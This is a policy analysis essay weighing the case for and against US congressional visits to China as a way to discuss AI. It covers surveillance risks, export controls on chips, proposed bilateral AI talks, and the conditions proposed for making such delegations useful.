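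This argument rests largely on an analogy with the Cold War. Qian and Thomas write that visits to the Soviet Union by presidents and members of Congress helped the United States gather information and keep arms control talks going. The analogy fits accidents between ships and planes fairly well but AI less well, because nobody can measure what an AI model can do as simply as American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles. Smith extended the argument to AI in a few sentences in Beijing. Baumgartner's article mentions AI only as a field in which the United States must cut red tape to stay ahead.

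Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House select committee on China, rejected diplomacy with China as "zombie engagement", by which he meant talk with no results. Qian and Thomas reply that even fruitless talks give clues to Chinese thinking and build relationships that may be useful in a crisis. Their claim is modest, but they don't name a crisis in which a member of Congress's contacts helped.

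Visits can also teach Chinese officials about Congress. Kennedy thinks these officials tend to assume that members criticize China to win elections or because they resent its rise. In person, members can explain their reasons, show that they differ among themselves, and point out where Congress and the White House agree. They can also say what China would have to do for Congress to lift a particular penalty. Kennedy believes Chinese officials refuse some compromises because they expect nothing in return.

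Qian and Thomas offer some evidence for this from the 2023 Senate visit. Chuck Schumer's group pressed Xi Jinping on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, adding to a wider diplomatic effort that ended in a Chinese commitment to do more. Qian and Thomas do not claim that the senators caused this commitment. The rest of the argument is mostly assertion.

Explaining Congress's role may be the most useful thing a visitor could do on AI. Chinese officials might reasonably assume that Trump can trade away chip controls as he likes, and a senator could tell them that Congress may write the controls into law anyway. But a senator who explains how a penalty might end comes close to negotiating over it.

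### Objections to the visits

The host has a good deal of control over which factories a visitor sees. McCallum and Featherston favor travel but warn against curated itineraries, and Ro Khanna's reaction to the 2025 trip helps show why. Qian and Thomas quote with approval his remark that he had not realized how "advanced" Shanghai was. But Shanghai is one of China's richest cities, and a visitor who saw only Shanghai would get too favorable an impression of the country.

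The best reply to the objection that China stages these visits is that Baumgartner took the same trip and came away with a different impression. He called China "strong, but brittle" and wrote about its debt, its shrinking population and its surveillance of its own citizens. He presumably knew most of this from reading, which suggests that preparation offers some protection against a staged program. There is fair evidence that China manages what visitors see, but little evidence that this has deceived members of Congress. The objection matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a company can demonstrate a finished product without mentioning failed safety tests or where it got its chips.

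Other critics say that Beijing uses contact for publicity and to soften American policy. Mike Pompeo gave this reason in 2020 for ending exchanges that China paid for. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who now chairs the select committee, is similarly worried about Chinese influence inside the United States. In April 2026 he and another committee chairman asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to examine tax-exempt American groups with ties to the United Front, the Chinese Communist Party's network for winning over people outside the party (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Their request would affect congressional travel only if such a group paid for a trip, and Moolenaar does not seem to have opposed the recent delegations.

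The Diplomat calls the select committee the face of "quarantinism", the belief that Americans should keep contact with China to a minimum because it is dangerous. Smith has called the committee "a China-bashing committee", but its members do not all think alike. Khanna, who went to China with Smith, is now its senior Democrat. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he asked a witness at a 2026 hearing whether national security required "smart regulations" for AI, and another Democrat, André Carson, called the competition over AI a defining race.

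Qian and Thomas call it an insult to suggest that routine hospitality would turn American policymakers into apologists for Beijing. Their objection doesn't prove the point, but the travelers' later conduct supports it. Baumgartner called for a network of alliances to deter China after he returned, and members who have visited still disagree about policy. Chinese leaders clearly want a friendlier Congress, since they ask their visitors for one, but there is no evidence so far that the recent visits have made Congress friendlier on AI or any other issue.

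Hearing from several Americans might also leave Beijing less sure of the US position, especially if a visitor contradicts the President. This objection is mostly hypothetical, and nobody seems to have pressed it against the recent trips. Smith has a related fear that some members would go to China only to "bang their shoe on the table". But Beijing hears conflicting views from Congress even without the visits. Responsible Statecraft reported that while Smith's group was talking about communication, colleagues from both parties were attacking China and comparing Xi to Hitler.

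Ricketts gave the best answer at the January event, saying that members can act as "additional ambassadors" and, because they often outlast administrations, can tell foreign governments which American policies are likely to last. He was talking mainly about visits to allies, where a senator usually repeats the official line. In Beijing, telling officials which policies are likely to last could undercut a president who wants a deal.

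The risk of confusion is greater on AI because Americans want very different things from China. Chinese officials who met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Maria Cantwell in the same month might well wonder whether the United States wanted to keep AI models away from criminals or to consider a pause in AI development.

The best-supported objection is that travelers expose themselves to surveillance. Smith complained about spying on embassy staff, and Kennedy points to China's investigations of consulting firms and its revised counter-espionage law. The usual reply is that travelers should carry temporary phones and laptops, which The Diplomat calls "a must", and attend security briefings before they leave. Staying at home does not remove the risk, since the select committee has reportedly been a target of Chinese espionage itself, as Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute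 notes in *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

Temporary phones don't protect the Chinese people whom members meet. Kennedy wants the Chinese government to promise not to watch or harass these people before, during or after a visit. Such a promise would matter a great deal for discussions of AI, because a researcher in Beijing who speaks frankly about a safety failure could face harassment after the delegation leaves.

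Members of Congress know few AI secrets, and some of the best-known ways of copying American AI can be used remotely. In 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. An engineer from an American AI company could ask sharper questions than the members, but bringing one would increase the risk of a leak because the engineer would be a more valuable target for Chinese intelligence.

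### Whether to talk to China about AI at all

When the May 2026 summit produced a plan for AI talks, senators did not divide along party lines. Semafor set out three views:

- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the talks but wanted to see the details.
- James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them, because the two leading countries needed "some kind of international agreement".
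- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did not "see the path right now", doubted that China was trustworthy and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Moolenaar is at least as distrustful as Blumenthal. After a trade truce in late 2025, he said the Chinese Communist Party had no "tradition of integrity and keeping commitments", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls.

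How much this distrust matters depends on the purpose of the talks. Representative James Walkinshaw has pointed to rogue AI agents as a shared danger. Warning the other country about one would require little trust, since a government that ignored the warning would mainly hurt itself. A mutual pause in development would require much more trust because the side that cheated would gain an advantage, and Blumenthal's doubts would be hard to answer without reliable inspection.

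Supporters of talks often start with modest aims. In a September 2026 letter, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats asked for a "focused and practical" dialogue that would reduce miscalculation and deal with dangers neither country can manage alone. Some kind of dialogue had support from both parties in May, but the senators who asked for a formal agreement in September were all Democrats.

Before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the administration was right to put AI on the agenda. Recent American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, and people could misuse either country's models to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Carnegie also thought skepticism about official talks was appropriate. Each side complained about the other at the 2024 Geneva meeting, which gives that skepticism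 some basis. Carnegie's evidence shows that the danger is serious, which is a good reason to try talking, but it does not show that talks would reduce the danger.

Some critics object more to letting Chinese experts advise Americans than to talking with China. In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a discussion at the Capitol about AI as an existential threat. The speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and a Washington Post editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

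Rosen, who quotes both criticisms, went further, suggesting that Beijing was working through Sanders to slow the building of American data centers. His article offers no evidence for this beyond the invitation to the two scholars, and Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centers in March. Bessent himself announced talks with Beijing about two weeks after the event. This did not contradict his criticism, because he had objected to Chinese advice on American rules, not to talks between governments.

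Razdan said in July 2026 that the two countries were still pursuing dialogue on AI safety even as many of the channels that had helped them understand each other were narrowing. If so, congressional visits could help make up for this, but only if the visitors can meet people who work on AI.

### Whether AI talks would weaken export controls

AI talks could weaken export controls if China demanded chips in return for promises on safety, or if members of Congress lost interest in restricting a country they had begun to see as a partner. Shortly before the May summit, Coons warned against "giving away the store" for "fig leaves", though he was speaking of negotiations with China in general.

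At a think tank event later that month, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was asked how to approach AI talks. He responded by warning that chip sales could make the United States "a loser", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make America a 'loser'* (2026). The next month, Feith (2026) told senators in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

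Coons argues that AI depends on energy, talent and chips, and that the United States is behind on energy and talent. He called selling China the best chips "strategically reckless" because it would give up the United States' only lasting advantage. He and Ricketts have proposed a bill that would stop new licenses for the more advanced chips without revoking those already granted. The commerce secretary could revise the limit after about thirty months.

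In at least one case, negotiation loosened a control. In September 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would extend licensing requirements to companies majority-owned by firms on its restricted lists. Weeks later it suspended the rule, and in exchange China suspended its export controls on rare earths, Kharon reported. However, China made no promise on AI safety as part of this trade bargain.

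Business arguments have also weakened support for controls. By September 2025, resistance in Congress to chip sales was fading, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia and Trump administration officials argued that having Chinese companies rely on American technology, rather than that of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei, was good for national security.

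So far, talks on AI have not had the same effect. About two weeks after China announced the AI dialogue in May 2026, the administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. Moolenaar welcomed the decision in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). In November, the week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he was still urging Congress to pass bipartisan export controls, according to *ICYMI* (2026), a committee press release. Six months is a short period to judge by, and officials may have prepared the June restriction before the summit. The objection is still a fair warning to government negotiators, but it applies much less to a congressional delegation, which cannot trade export controls away.

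Members of both parties have stayed wary of China throughout the recent visits. On May 1, 2026, three days before Steve Daines's office announced his delegation, nine Republican and seven Democratic senators, led by Coons and Ricketts, introduced a resolution that calls the threats from China a top foreign policy priority. Its eight aims include deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, peace across the Taiwan Strait and continued American leadership in AI, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Ricketts, 14 colleagues introduce bipartisan resolution highlighting Chinese threat* (2026). None of the aims concerns AI safety, and none opposes travel to China or talks with it.

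None of the 11 senators who visited China in 2023 or 2026 sponsored the resolution. This is weak evidence that senators who visit worry less about China, because a random group of 16 senators, the number who sponsored it, would include none of the 11 about one time in eight. Some sponsors were also open to dialogue. Kim said later that month that he was open to AI talks, and Tammy Duckworth, another sponsor, signed the September letter asking for an AI agreement.

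### What would make a visit useful

Most supporters of the visits attach conditions. Several depend on China, so Congress can ask for them but cannot bring them about.

| Condition | Proposed by | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Open access and candid conversation | McCallum and Featherston | China |
| Members choose whom they meet and where they go | Scott Kennedy | China |
| No harassment of the Chinese people they meet | Scott Kennedy | China |
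| An end to entry bans on members | Scott Kennedy | China |
| Both hawks and doves in the group | Scott Kennedy | Congress |
| Members of both parties who want to engage | Adam Smith | Congress |
| Prompt disclosure of funding, purpose and itinerary | Qian and Thomas | Congress |
| No lobbyists on the trip | Qian and Thomas | Congress |
| Security briefings before departure | Qian and Thomas | Congress and the State Department |

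Kennedy and Smith disagree about who should go. Smith would choose "thoughtful members who want to engage" and leave out those who only want to shout. Kennedy wants hawks to go too, because they can explain why Congress supports tough policies and say which Chinese concessions might change its mind. Kennedy has the better argument if the aim is to explain Congress, because a delegation made up only of members who favor dialogue would mislead Chinese officials about how Congress is likely to vote on chips.

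McCallum and Featherston suggest bringing state officials too, as Duckworth did on a trip to Taiwan in July 2026. That could be useful on AI, since American states also regulate it.

None of these authors asks for technical staff. Kennedy wants congressional aides to travel because many have little time to study China among the many other subjects they cover, but he does not suggest choosing specialists. A specialist would make a real difference on AI. If a member asked a regulator whether the government had ever refused to let a company release a model, and the regulator said yes, a specialist would know to ask whether the model was dangerous or had merely given politically unwelcome answers. Sending precise questions before the visit would also help, because the ministry could then choose officials able to answer them.

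The answers would be more valuable if delegations followed up on them. The USCC already plans yearly visits. A congressional committee could also visit every year, ask Chinese regulators the same few questions each time, and publish the answers side by side. Readers would soon see whether the answers were changing or officials were repeating a prepared text.

One proposed delegation might have met several of these conditions. In August 2025 the CSIS health-security group suggested to Ambassador David Perdue that the group organize a bipartisan congressional trip to China in early 2026. The group had specialists, a fairly narrow subject and recent contacts with Chinese officials who had raised the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. No such trip appears among the known delegations up to September 2026.
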